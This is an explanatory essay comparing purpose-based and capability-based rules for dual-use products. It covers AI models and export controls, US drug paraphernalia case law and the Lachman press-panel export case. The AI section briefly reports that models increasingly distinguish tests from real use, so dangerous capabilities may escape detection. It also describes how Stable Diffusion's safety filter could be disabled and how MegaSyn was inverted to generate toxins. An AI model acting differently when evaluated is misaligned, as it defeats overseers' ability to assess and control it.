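# Design intent versus capability in rules for dual-use AI systems

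## The choice between purpose and capability

Laws on dual-use technology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, can restrict products based on what their makers designed them for, what they can do, or a mix of the two. The choice is awkward for artificial intelligence (AI) because one test may restrict a system that the other would leave alone. Claude Code Security, which the AI company Anthropic launched in February 2026, scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to approve. In the launch announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), Anthropic described the product as a tool for defenders and admitted that the abilities behind it could also help attackers.

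An official who classified this product by purpose would group it with antivirus programs, while one who classified it by capability might group it with break-in tools. Both would have the facts right, since a precise account of a flaw helps both the person repairing the program and the person trying to break into it. On its product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic writes that AI models can build working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) and can also help defenders ship fixes, and adds, "The outcome depends on how they're used."

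Export law defines "dual use" more narrowly than writers on AI policy tend to. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines a dual-use item in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* as one with civil applications and also military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. EUR-Lex, the European Union's official law website, defines dual-use items more simply as items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the wider sense, applying the phrase to models with potential for both harm and benefit.

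### What a rule can turn on

Every restriction needs a test for which products or sales it covers. A design-intent test is based on what the maker designed or marketed the product to do. Officials look for evidence of that purpose in advertisements, manuals, internal messages, the product's features and the kind of customer the maker sought. Much of this evidence appears only when the product goes on sale, so before then officials rely on design documents and what the maker says the product is for.

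A capability test makes the maker's purpose irrelevant. The evidence comes from measurements, such as the precision of a machine tool, the speed of a chip, or the share of hacking tasks that a model completes. Officials can take these measurements before anyone has bought the product, provided they have access to it and know what to look for.

An end-use control depends on who will use an item or for what purpose, so it can apply to ordinary items. Officials need evidence about the buyer, such as its identity, other business and stated plans, so they can rarely act before there is a sale to examine. Actual harm is better evidence of use than any buyer's statement, and criminal law mostly applies after harm has occurred.

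The timing matters because officials who act early know less. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone obtains the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse does damage, and others respond. At the first step, a language model developer who is asked for the best way to hack a certain network cannot tell whether the question comes from a criminal or a security professional. An investigator at a later step can look at what the person did with the answer, which is one reason societies usually deal with deliberate harm by finding and punishing offenders. There are many exceptions, including chemical weapons treaties, which restrict the ingredients as well as the weapons. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the damage from a chemical attack is hard to limit once the attack is under way.

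### Two kinds of error

A rule can miss harmful products and catch harmless ones, whatever triggers it. Anderljung and Hazell describe both errors in filters on early image generators. A user could get a violent picture past the filter by asking for a horse on its side in a puddle of red liquid, while a crude word filter might block a request about the breast stroke.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two tests make different errors. Suppose that criminals use 10 of 100 software tools to break into computers, and that the other 90 do no harm. The makers of 4 of the dangerous tools advertise them for break-ins, while the makers of the other 6 call theirs "security testing" software. Nine of the 10 are powerful enough to meet a technical definition of a break-in tool, and the tenth, one of the 4 advertised for break-ins, is too weak. Of the 90 harmless tools, 20 meet the definition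 because honest testers need that power too. Another harmless tool, a game, is too weak to meet the definition, but its advertising promises break-ins.

| Invented example: the rule covers a tool if | Dangerous tools covered | Dangerous tools missed | Harmless tools caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| its maker designed or marketed it for break-ins | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| it meets the technical definition | 9 | 1 | 20 |
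| both are true | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| either is true | 10 | 0 | 21 |

Moving from the first rule to the second restricts five more dangerous tools and nineteen more harmless ones. If restricting a dangerous tool prevents harm *H*, and restricting a harmless one destroys value *V*, the second rule is better when 5*H* is greater than 19*V*, or when *H* is more than 3.8 times *V*. Because the stakes differ, a regulator of nerve agents and a regulator of lockpicks could reasonably choose different rules.

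Anderljung and Hazell give a more general formula, which defines what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff as the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio is the number of misuses over the number of legitimate uses, times the average harm of a misuse over the average value of a legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses that a restriction covers over the share of legitimate uses that it covers, times its average effect on those misuses over its average effect on those legitimate uses. If each tool in the example counts as one use and a restriction stops that use completely, the design-intent test has a Targetedness Ratio of 40% over 1.1%, which is 36, and the capability test has one of 90% over 22%, which is about 4. The design-intent test is much better targeted, but it leaves six of the ten dangerous tools on sale, so a regulator needs to know both the ratio and the number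 of dangerous tools missed.

### Loopholes, alterations and exemptions

The example also assumes that sellers don't change their advertising in response to the law. Once a design-intent law is in force, makers who advertised break-ins have good reason to advertise "security testing" instead. This is the declared-purpose loophole, in which a seller escapes a rule by stating an innocent purpose for a product that can also serve the restricted one. Courts can respond by inferring purpose from a product's features, advertising and usual use, whatever the seller claims. End-use controls have a similar weakness, because buyers can lie about their plans.

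Reconfiguration means changing a product after sale or release so that it does what the rule was meant to restrict. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 case in which two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that generates candidate drug molecules and normally penalises toxic ones, and reversed the setting so that it favoured them. In a few hours, a 2015 laptop produced a list of over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. An inspector checking either MegaSyn's purpose or its capabilities would have found drug discovery, unless the capability test included reversing the setting.

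A catch-and-release rule first covers a broad class of items and then exempts those that meet listed conditions, as the 2013 US definition of "specially designed" does. In the invented example, a legislature might cover all 29 tools that meet the technical definition and then exempt any whose maker sells only to verified testers. This rule would cover fewer harmless tools, but it would also exempt any dangerous tool that met the conditions.

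### How export control works

Export control, the system governments use to decide which goods, software and know-how may leave a country, uses all three triggers at once. It starts from a control list, which names the items that need a licence for export and usually gives a technical description of each. The US Commerce Control List has ten categories, including nuclear items, computers and propulsion systems, according to the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*. An exporter checks its product against the list. If the product matches an entry that requires a licence for the destination, the exporter applies for one, and officials grant or refuse it.

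Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes two ways such lists can cover software. A program can be controlled because its own technical parameters match an entry, which is a capability test. It can also be controlled because someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item, which is closer to a design-intent test. Some governments interpret that phrase more strictly than others. Most software that is sold at retail or is in the public domain is exempt, even if it meets one of these tests.

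End-use controls, which officials also call catch-all controls, supplement the list. They apply to unlisted items destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme or for the makers of delivery systems for such weapons, and to items for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. For example, an unlisted pump can need a licence if the buyer makes chemical weapons. The American regulations also let BIS control any item that warrants it, dual-use or not, unless another agency has exclusive charge of its export.

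These rules are harder to enforce for software than for pumps. A program or a trained AI model usually crosses a border as a data transfer, so customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect. Brockmann notes that authorities have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

### Why AI strains the choice

A design-intent test assumes that a system was designed for a particular purpose. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) contrast two ways of building AI. Developers train a task-specific system to predict one kind of outcome, and can then check how well it does so. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and be part of many products. Developers train it on something like filling in missing words, and customers then use it for hiring decisions, children's stories, legal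 drafting or computer code.

That broad training can produce dangerous abilities as by-products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, into a method that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic describes this ability as a direct result of the model's broader skill with code. An investigator might therefore find no plan to build a break-in tool in the company's files, even though the model has the ability.

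Brockmann suggests looking at training data for evidence of purpose, because selecting and labeling data for a narrow military task reveals a good deal about a developer's goal. Many arms producers commission their own data sets. But off-the-shelf models for general use can also end up in weapons and surveillance systems, and in SIPRI's view governments could not control all transfers of these models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

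Capability tests raise a different difficulty, because nobody may know what a model can do when the decision is made. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces how definitions of AI came to allow for this possibility. Early definitions assumed that a system would perform the tasks its developers had built it for, while a 2022 proposal already allowed for "unintended purposes". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards (training, filters and access rules against misuse) because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies thus acted on less evidence than proof of a capability.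 Wang and colleagues add that test questions often differ greatly from the work people give these models. They also observe that regulators writing rules for models themselves have little to base them on except technical properties, such as the computing power used in training.

The model can also change after it is tested. Other people can fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, and Wang and colleagues note that they can do so without knowing how the original developer built it. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come after the initial training. Some come from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. Others come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

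How much a developer can do about later changes depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut off customers. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks, with fewer blocks on what they may ask. This is in effect a private end-use control that can continue after the sale. Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers then lose control. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

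Specialists draw different conclusions. Wang and colleagues want regulation to target use cases and their effects, because rules for general-purpose models as such end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, responds to the common demand that governments regulate uses rather than the technology. It argues that governments in many fields already regulate at several stages of a product's life, and that electricity, to which AI is often compared, is highly regulated. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities where the potential harm is high, later measures do too little and the restriction can be aimed fairly closely at misuse. Much of the disagreement is about what authorities can still achieve after someone has used a model harmfully. They can order changes to a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants,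 but if an attacker sought to make a new nerve agent, Anderljung and Hazell would want them to intervene at the planning stage.

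## Drug paraphernalia laws in the United States

In the 1970s, American legislators had to choose whether to regulate pipes, spoons and weighing scales by purpose or by capability. A capability test would have been of little use, because almost anything that can hold smoke or powder can hold a drug. They wrote laws about what the goods were for, and the courts then spent about fifteen years deciding whose purpose counted and how a prosecutor could prove it.

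Drug paraphernalia is equipment for making, hiding or taking illegal drugs. It first went on sale in commercial quantities in the mid-1960s, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Importation of Certain Drug Paraphernalia into the United States* (1989), and by the late 1970s an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 businesses sold it. People called the specialist stores "head shops", after a slang word for a frequent drug user. Estimates of yearly sales ranged from $50 million to $3 billion.

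*State and Local Experience with Drug Paraphernalia Laws*, a 1988 National Institute of Justice study by Kerry Murphy Healey, draws on interviews with 200 police officers, prosecutors and state attorneys. It traces the campaign against shops that sold drug paraphernalia to a parents' group formed in DeKalb, Georgia, in 1977. Campaigners argued that open sales taught young people that society tolerated drug abuse. By 1980, local governments in 13 states had passed about 77 ordinances. Merchants pooled their money to challenge the ordinances in court, and judges often struck them down as too broad or too vague.

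### The Model Act and the village ordinance

In May 1979 the White House asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to draft a law that states could adopt and courts would uphold. The agency finished its Model Drug Paraphernalia Act that August, drawing on existing laws about equipment for moonshining, gambling and counterfeiting. Its definition covered items "used, intended for use, or designed for use" with illegal drugs. A seller broke the law by delivering such an item when he knew, or reasonably should have known, that someone would use it with drugs, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit recounted in *United States v. Mishra* (1992). A pipe that was legal to sell in a tobacconist's could therefore be illegal to sell in a head shop. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia had adopted the act in some form by the end of 1987.

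The leading case on this kind of wording concerned an older, milder law in the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois. In 1978 the village began requiring a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The licence cost $150, and the shop had to record each buyer's name and address for the police to inspect. The village attorney's guidelines explained which goods needed a licence. Brightly coloured cigarette paper needed one, but white paper did not. Roach clips, which hold the last burning end of a marijuana cigarette, always needed one. Whether an ordinary pipe did depended on what the shop had put next to it.

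A store called The Flipside sued instead of applying for a license. An appeals court found the ordinance too vague and worried that it might cover paper clips sold beside *Rolling Stone* magazine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Village of Hoffman Estates et al. v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982) and gave the two parts of the phrase separate meanings. "Designed for use" referred to the manufacturer's work and covered at least items whose physical features lead people to use them mainly with illegal drugs. "Marketed for use" referred to the retailer's deliberate display, since a shop could hardly market goods for a particular use without intending that use.

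The Flipside was an easy case under both the design and marketing halves of the rule. It sold roach clips, and it had placed the magazine *High Times* and a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine* close to its pipes. It had also posted a sign in the same part of the store requiring customers to be 18 to buy "head supplies". A more careful retailer could have escaped the marketing half by moving the magazine and book and taking down the sign, but its roach clips would still have fallen under the design half, which depended on how the manufacturer made them.

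### What the federal statute catches and releases

Mail-order firms in states without strict paraphernalia laws could sell to buyers in states that had them, so Congress passed the Mail Order Drug Paraphernalia Control Act in 1986. In 1990, Congress moved the definition of paraphernalia into a new section of the U.S. Code, *Drug paraphernalia*, which covers any sale, by mail or over the counter. Under that definition, paraphernalia is any equipment, product or material "primarily intended or designed for use" in making, concealing or taking an illegal drug. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

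Fifteen examples follow the definition:

- pipes of metal, wood, acrylic, glass, stone, plastic or ceramic
- water pipes
- carburetion tubes and devices, which mix air into the smoke
- smoking and carburetion masks
- roach clips
- miniature spoons that hold a tenth of a cubic centimetre or less
- chamber pipes
- carburetor pipes
- electric pipes
- air-driven pipes
- chillums, which are straight conical pipes
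- bongs
- ice pipes or chillers
- wired cigarette papers
- cocaine freebase kits, for turning cocaine into a form that people can smoke

The listed items are examples of things "primarily intended or designed" for drugs, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit read the statute as covering a listed item only when the prosecution shows that it fits that phrase. Showing this is a formality for a freebase kit but may decide a case about a wooden pipe. The Supreme Court has described the listed items as per se paraphernalia, meaning that they count by their nature, which overstates how much the list settles.

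The DEA's account of the bong, reported by the U.S. International Trade Commission, shows how officials infer an object's purpose from its design. The bowl is too small for a tobacco smoker, who would have to keep refilling it. The bong is made of glass, metal or another nonporous material that is easy to clean of marijuana resin, whereas tobacco smokers like a porous pipe that absorbs the flavour. A large chamber and an air hole trap the smoke and force it deep into the lungs, and pipe smokers don't usually inhale that way. Merchants disputed such inferences. L. Page Maccubbin, a retailer, told Congress in 1986 that a small bowl did not show illegal intent, citing the "Between the Acts" pipe, made for a short smoke during a theatre interval.

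When an item's features don't settle whether it is drug paraphernalia, a court may consider eight factors and anything else logically relevant. Each factor can count for or against the seller, as the invented examples in this table show.

| Factor in the statute | Evidence that helps catch an item | Evidence that helps release it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions supplied with it | A clerk explains how to smoke cocaine with it | A leaflet explains how to pack tobacco |
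| Descriptive materials | The box shows a marijuana leaf | The box shows a postal parcel |
| National and local advertising | An advertisement promises a "high" | An advertisement addresses jewellers |
| Manner of display | Scales stand among bongs | Scales stand among envelopes |
| Whether the owner is a legitimate supplier | The shop has no other trade in such goods | The shop is a licensed tobacco dealer |
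| Share of the business's total sales | The item brings in most of the revenue | The item brings in very little |
| Legitimate uses in the community | Local people have no other use for it | Many households own one |
| Expert testimony | A narcotics officer has seen only drug use | A tobacconist sells it to pipe smokers |

A seller controls the first four factors almost completely and can improve them quickly. The item's share of sales takes longer to change, although a shop can lower it by stocking other goods. The seller has little control over how the community uses the item, so this factor is the most useful evidence against a seller who has learned to be discreet.

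The statute exempts anyone whom local, state or federal law authorises to make, possess or distribute drug paraphernalia. It also exempts any item "traditionally intended for use with tobacco products", including pipes and papers, that a business sells in the normal lawful course of trade. This second exemption covers most wooden pipes, even though the statute lists them as examples of paraphernalia.

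Congress originally exempted items "primarily" intended for tobacco, then changed the word to "traditionally" in 1988. The Trade Commission reasoned that Congress made the change because an item's primary use can shift from tobacco to drugs over the years, while its traditional use stays the same. On that reading, a briar pipe remains exempt even if many marijuana smokers start using briar pipes.

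Even with the exemption, the importer Contempo argued in *United States v. 57,261 Items of Drug Paraphernalia* (1989) that the government was stretching the law to cover pipes for ordinary tobacco. Customs officers had seized a shipment of its ceramic goods, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the seizure. Official descriptions can also be much broader than the statute. Get Smart About Drugs, a US government information site for parents, lists plain cigarette papers and e-cigarettes as examples of paraphernalia.

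### Whose intent? Posters 'N' Things

The phrase "primarily intended" does not specify whose intent matters. At a House hearing in 1986, Representative Mel Levine, the bill's sponsor, said it would be the intent of the defendant on trial. *Resolving Statutory Ambiguity with a Split Scienter Approach* (Kleine-Kracht, 1993) found that federal appeals courts had since divided three ways. The Eighth Circuit looked only at objective evidence about the goods. The Sixth and Tenth required proof of the seller's own intent. The Second and Third required proof of intent when an item also had lawful uses, but not when its design already showed that it was meant for drug use.

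The Supreme Court settled the question in a case from Iowa. In 1977 Lana Christine Acty formed a company, Posters 'N' Things, which ran a diet-aid store, an art gallery and a general merchandise outlet named Forbidden Fruit. Police received complaints about the outlet, and officers investigating drug cases kept finding goods from it. In March 1990 they searched Acty's home and business and seized pipes, bongs, scales and roach clips. They also took mannitol and inositol, two powders used to dilute cocaine, and advertisements for "Coke Kits" and "Free Base Kits". A jury convicted Acty and the company of paraphernalia offences, and also convicted Acty of money laundering and of aiding cocaine manufacture and distribution. The judge sentenced her to nine years in prison and fined her $150,000.

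In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the defendants' convictions. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion distinguishes what makes an item paraphernalia from what makes its seller guilty.

The opinion begins with items "designed for use" with drugs, which a court identifies by their objective features, regardless of what the seller knows or intends. Bongs and freebase kits qualify because their only other uses are contrived, such as putting flowers in a bong.

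The justices found the phrase "primarily intended for use" with drugs harder to interpret. The majority decided that these words, too, set an objective standard and refer generally to an item's likely use. It relied on the statute's structure. The phrase introduces a list of objects, some of which must qualify as paraphernalia whatever a particular seller intends. The eight factors mostly concern how people in the community use an item. The DEA's Model Act had told courts to consider an owner's statements and other direct evidence of the owner's intent, but Congress left those factors out when it copied the list. The tobacco exemption also supported an objective reading, because an item's traditional use does not depend on what one shopkeeper wants. The majority declined to let comments by one member, Levine, at a subcommittee hearing outweigh the text.

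This is objective intent, a purpose inferred from a product's features, advertising and usual use instead of from the seller's state of mind. Under that test alone, a shop assistant who did not know what the goods were for could have gone to prison. The majority therefore read a separate knowledge requirement into the statute, which does not contain the word "knowingly". The prosecution must prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs. It need not prove that the seller knew any one customer's plans or knew that the goods met the legal definition of paraphernalia.

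The majority considered and rejected a stricter rule that would have required drug use to be the seller's purpose. A shopkeeper's purpose is to sell things, and most sellers are indifferent to whether the buyer fills the pipe with tobacco or marijuana, because the profit is the same. Under a purpose requirement, a dealer in freebase kits could go free by showing that drug use was not his "conscious object".

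The same reasoning closes the declared-purpose loophole in its most popular form, the "for tobacco use only" label. A label on a bong does not alter its bowl or chamber, so the bong is still "designed for use" with drugs. On a plainer item, the label is one piece of evidence under the first two factors, and a jury can weigh it against how customers actually use the item. The label also does little to help a seller deny knowledge. A seller who has watched customers buy the same pipes for marijuana all year knows their likely use, even if the pipes are labelled for tobacco.

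Labels had caused more trouble for prosecutors under state laws that required proof of the seller's intent. By the late 1980s, the National Institute of Justice found, merchants routinely posted disclaimers or had customers sign statements promising lawful use. In 1986 a Florida court ordered police to return seized goods, partly because their search warrant application had not mentioned the disclaimers on the shop's signs and receipts. Prosecutors reported that disclaimers had not greatly reduced their ability to win convictions. But disclaimers did make cases slower and more expensive, because police had to explain in detail why each object was not what its label claimed. Some offices chose not to pursue these cases, so a disclaimer could protect a seller even if it would have failed at trial.

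### Scales, razor blades and paper clips

Most of the difficulty comes from goods that nearly everyone uses innocently. In footnote 11 of the 1994 opinion, the majority acknowledged that scales and razor blades as a general class may not be designed for use with drugs, but said that those in a particular store may be "primarily intended" for that use because of how the store displays and sells them.

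The outcome depends heavily on which subset of a product's sales a court considers. In an invented example, an office supplier sells 10,000 pocket scales a year, 50 of them to drug dealers, and a head shop sells 40 of the same model, 30 of them to dealers. Drug use accounts for 0.5% of the supplier's sales and 75% of the head shop's, so footnote 11 would allow a court to treat the head shop's scales as paraphernalia while exempting the supplier's. A court that looked only at the product would find that dealers bought 80 of 10,040 scales, or less than 1%, and would exempt them all. The Court did not name a percentage at which drug use becomes "likely".

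Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, agreed that Acty was guilty and that the prosecution didn't have to prove she wanted her customers to take drugs. But he thought such a wish should be enough to convict. His example was a drugstore owner who sells a drinking straw or a razor blade and tells the buyer how to take drugs with it. The straw is ordinary, and most people who buy straws use them for drinks. In Scalia's view, the owner's intent turns this one sale into a sale of paraphernalia. Otherwise, he argued, the words "primarily intended" would add nothing to "designed".

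Scalia also argued that the tobacco exemption counted against the majority's test. Ordinary tobacco pipes are not likely to be used with illegal drugs, so under that test tobacconists would never have been in danger of prosecution and would not have needed an exemption. He thought they needed one only because a prosecutor could accuse them of selling with unlawful intent.

The majority replied that a box of paper clips does not become contraband merely because a customer remarks that they would make excellent roach clips. An item's status depends on its likely use by customers generally, which one customer's remark doesn't change. Scalia had suggested in a footnote that a buyer's intended use might be enough if the seller knew of it.

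The majority's test may not cover a malicious seller who gives drug advice along with an everyday object. Scalia's would, but it would also make the legality of many otherwise lawful sales depend on what someone said at the counter. Both tests give the same result for a full-time head shop. The disagreement matters more for a general store, and it also arises with general-purpose software, including AI tools that can make abusive sexual images.

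### The vagueness objection

The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it forbids and not to leave police free to pick their targets. Paraphernalia sellers argued that a definition based on intended use failed both requirements. Their fears about enforcement had some basis. In their testimony, the village attorney, village president and police chief of Hoffman Estates showed confusion over whether the village's ordinance covered certain items, and they relied heavily on the judgment of individual officers.

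The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged this in 1982 but upheld the ordinance. A business that challenges a law before it is enforced must show that the law is vague in all its applications, unless the law reaches a substantial amount of constitutionally protected conduct. The Flipside could not show that, because the ordinance clearly covered some of its stock. The Court left unclear cases, such as a paper clip sold beside *Rolling Stone*, to be decided if a shop was prosecuted. It also expected businesses to read the laws that apply to them and to seek clarification when in doubt. The Flipside's owner had asked the village attorney which goods the ordinance covered and had removed some on the attorney's advice, but the store sued without using the village's formal procedure for clarifying its rules.

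Ten years later Akhil Mishra, who owned three stores in Pittsburgh, made the same objection to the federal statute. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit responded by citing a 1930 Supreme Court decision, which said that wherever the law draws a line, some cases will fall close to it on either side, but anyone who thinks about it will know when he is near the line. The court reasoned that the statute's fifteen examples made its core meaning clear, and that requiring proof of the seller's state of mind protected people who crossed the line by accident.

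In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly, finding that the list, the eight factors, the tobacco exemption and the knowledge requirement together gave Acty ample warning. It said that applying the statute to scales, razor blades and mirrors "may raise more serious concerns", but that Acty's case did not present them because she ran a full-scale head shop. The Court therefore did not decide how much warning the law gives an honest hardware store, the case where the objection is strongest.

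In Healey's survey, 23% of police and prosecutors considered their own law's definition too vague to enforce with confidence. The U.S. International Trade Commission called the federal definition ambiguous and recommended a shorter list of eleven products that would automatically count as paraphernalia, leaving out wooden pipes, roach clips, miniature spoons and wired papers. But when Healey's interviewers proposed removing common dual-use goods such as rolling papers and pipes from the Model Act, 63% of the prosecutors and attorneys general strongly opposed it, because ambiguous goods on display helped them prove what the worst items were for.

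### Syringes and test strips

A likely-use test can be right about how people use a product and still restrict it when it should not. People who inject heroin use clean syringes to take an illegal drug, but clean syringes also protect them from infections spread through shared needles. The Trade Commission included syringes in its survey of paraphernalia, along with kits for testing a drug's purity, even though it noted that manufacturers do not design syringes specifically for illicit drugs.

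Drug paraphernalia laws can also prohibit fentanyl test strips. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that can kill in very small amounts, and dealers mix it into other drugs. To check for it, a user dissolves a little of a drug in water and dips a strip in the solution. The Model Act's definition of paraphernalia includes equipment for testing and analysing drugs, so states that copied it in the 1980s had outlawed the strips long before anyone sold them for this purpose. An objective intent test doesn't exempt strips sold to drug users, because both the maker and the seller know they are for use with illegal drugs. A disclaimer denying this use would be false and would defeat the purpose of selling the strips.

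Legislatures have responded by exempting such goods by name. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine in *New England Accessories Trade Ass'n v. Tierney* (1981), Maine's original law paired a broad definition and fourteen factors with an outright exemption for hypodermic apparatus. Most states have since exempted fentanyl test strips. The federal statute does not exempt syringes or test strips by name, but it does exempt people whom state or local law authorises to distribute paraphernalia, which should protect a state-approved syringe programme.

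Exemptions for named products arrive late, because a legislature has to notice the problem and agree to act, and they cover only what the drafters thought of. An exemption that mentions only fentanyl test strips doesn't cover strips that detect a newer contaminant. Limiting the definition of paraphernalia to goods that make drug use more dangerous would avoid these problems, but courts would then have to judge each product's health effects, which is much harder than judging the purpose of an item such as a bong.

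### Effects on sales and drug use

The best evidence on sales is Healey's survey for the National Institute of Justice, which is nearly forty years old. Among police and sheriffs who remembered head shops in their area before the laws, 45% reported none when interviewed. In 28% of jurisdictions with laws in force, most or all head shops had closed without a prosecution. About two-thirds of police and prosecutors in these jurisdictions thought the laws had been very or somewhat effective in removing the more blatant items from the remaining shops.

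Much of the trade changed form instead of disappearing. Retailers who used to sell complete freebase kits began to sell the implements and chemicals separately, leaving the buyer to put them together. This simple reconfiguration works because each part has some lawful use that the assembled kit lacks. Sellers began advertising cocaine equipment as an "Executive Snuff Kit". Some shops stocked a range of laxatives so that selling mannitol, a laxative also used to dilute cocaine, would look innocent. Police still routinely found paraphernalia when they made drug arrests, and 35% of them attributed much of the supply to mail-order catalogues. Healey concluded that until all states had similar laws, the ban was "a primarily cosmetic policy".

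Enforcement also took a lot of effort for a minor offence. An average head shop investigation took 38 hours of police time, and 39% of prosecutors had difficulty proving the intent their law required. Many prosecutors handled only one or two such cases in a career. Convictions usually brought probation, a small fine or an agreement to stop selling, which a profitable shop could withstand.

Federal results are even harder to interpret. Customs officers seized about $13.6 million worth of goods between April 1988 and the summer of 1989, but the U.S. International Trade Commission had no figure for total imports to compare this with. The commission believed that the 1986 act had helped curtail goods with no lawful use and had pushed sellers of dual-use goods to market and distribute them in new ways.

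This evidence does not show that the laws reduced drug use. Healey's figures are the impressions of officials, some of whom she had selected because they had prosecuted head shops, and the survey did not compare drug use in states with and without the laws. Supporters could reply that the laws had the more modest aim of stopping shops from presenting drug use as normal. Harry Myers, a DEA lawyer, judged them by that standard in 1984. He wrote that merchants in every state with the Model Act had stopped explaining how to use their products with drugs and had taken down the posters, but he reported "mixed results" on sales of the equipment itself.

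## The press control panel sold to India: United States v. Lachman

Fiber Materials, a Maine company that worked mostly for the US military, supplied an Indian defence laboratory with a large industrial press in pieces from several countries, then sent its own engineers to assemble it. The press itself was foreign-made and needed no American licence, but the control panel came from the United States, and prosecutors spent fifteen years on a criminal case about it. The main legal question was whether the panel was "specially designed" for a kind of press that needed an export licence, given that it could also run presses that didn't.

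### The press and the five-inch limit

A hot isostatic press is a sealed chamber in which a furnace heats material while high-pressure gas or liquid squeezes it equally from every direction, making it denser and stronger. Fiber Materials specialised in treating carbon-carbon, a very light material that absorbs heat. The U.S. Department of Justice's *High-Tech Firms/Executives Sentenced in Export Case* (2005) lists the material's uses in missile nose tips, rocket nozzles and the heat shields that protect warheads re-entering the atmosphere.

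Chamber size matters because the part has to fit inside. An 18-inch chamber has about thirteen times the cross-section of a 4.9-inch one. In 1988 the US control list covered presses with chambers at least 5 inches wide. Exporting one to any country except Canada required a licence, as did exporting any "specially designed" components, accessories and controls for it. The stated reasons were national security and nuclear non-proliferation.

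In 1985, Fiber Materials contracted through its British subsidiary to supply a large press and a control panel to India's Defence Research and Development Laboratory. The First Circuit's *United States v. Lachman* (2004) gives the planned size of the press's chamber as 18 inches, although the same court had given it as 26 inches before the trial. Britain also set its licensing threshold at 5 inches, and the company could not get a licence.

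In January 1987 the company and the laboratory changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which the company would export from the United States. On the same day Maurice Subilia, the president of Fiber Materials, signed a letter promising that the equipment supplied with the press, including the panel, would have "added capacity" for "future expansion" to a larger vessel. In March 1988 the company also agreed to provide a large press and arranged for manufacturers in Switzerland and England to make its components. The small press and the panel left the United States the next month without a licence.

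In April 1991 the company's engineers assembled the large press in India and connected the American panel to it. According to the First Circuit in *United States v. Lachman* (2008), the company warned the laboratory that running both presses from one panel would be impractical, and contracted to supply a second, smaller panel for the 4.9-inch press.

The defendants disputed parts of this story. Because a jury had convicted them, the appeal judges had to state the facts in the light most favourable to the prosecution. Walter Lachman, who chaired Fiber Materials and owned nearly all of it, maintained that the plan to use the panel with the large press resulted from the customer's later decisions.

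### How prosecutors proved the design

A grand jury indicted Lachman, Subilia, Fiber Materials and a subsidiary in 1993. The best evidence against them was the panel, which had controllers for five heating zones. The small press had two zones and could not have held five without ruining the structure of its chamber. A switch turned off the three extra controllers so that the panel could run the small press safely. According to the District Court for the District of Massachusetts in *United States v. Lachman* (2003), the company had bought that switch before it built the panel, and the large press it ordered in March 1988 had five zones. Prosecutors also presented evidence that Subilia had told his engineers to base the design on a panel for 20-inch presses.

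The defendants replied that they had designed, built and tested the panel only for the small press. They also argued that the listing covered individual controls, not a whole panel. The jury rejected both arguments in March 1995.

Reconfiguring the panel would have taken almost no work, because anyone in India could turn the switch back. Surendra Dhir, a Commerce Department official, stated in a pre-trial affidavit that a panel with excess capacity needed a licence unless the exporter "permanently" disabled that capacity. The case would have been harder if the exporter had shipped a two-zone panel with empty slots and posted three controllers a year later. The trial judge, Douglas Woodlock, told the jury to ask what the panel could do when it was shipped, so the defence could have argued that such a panel could not yet run a large press.

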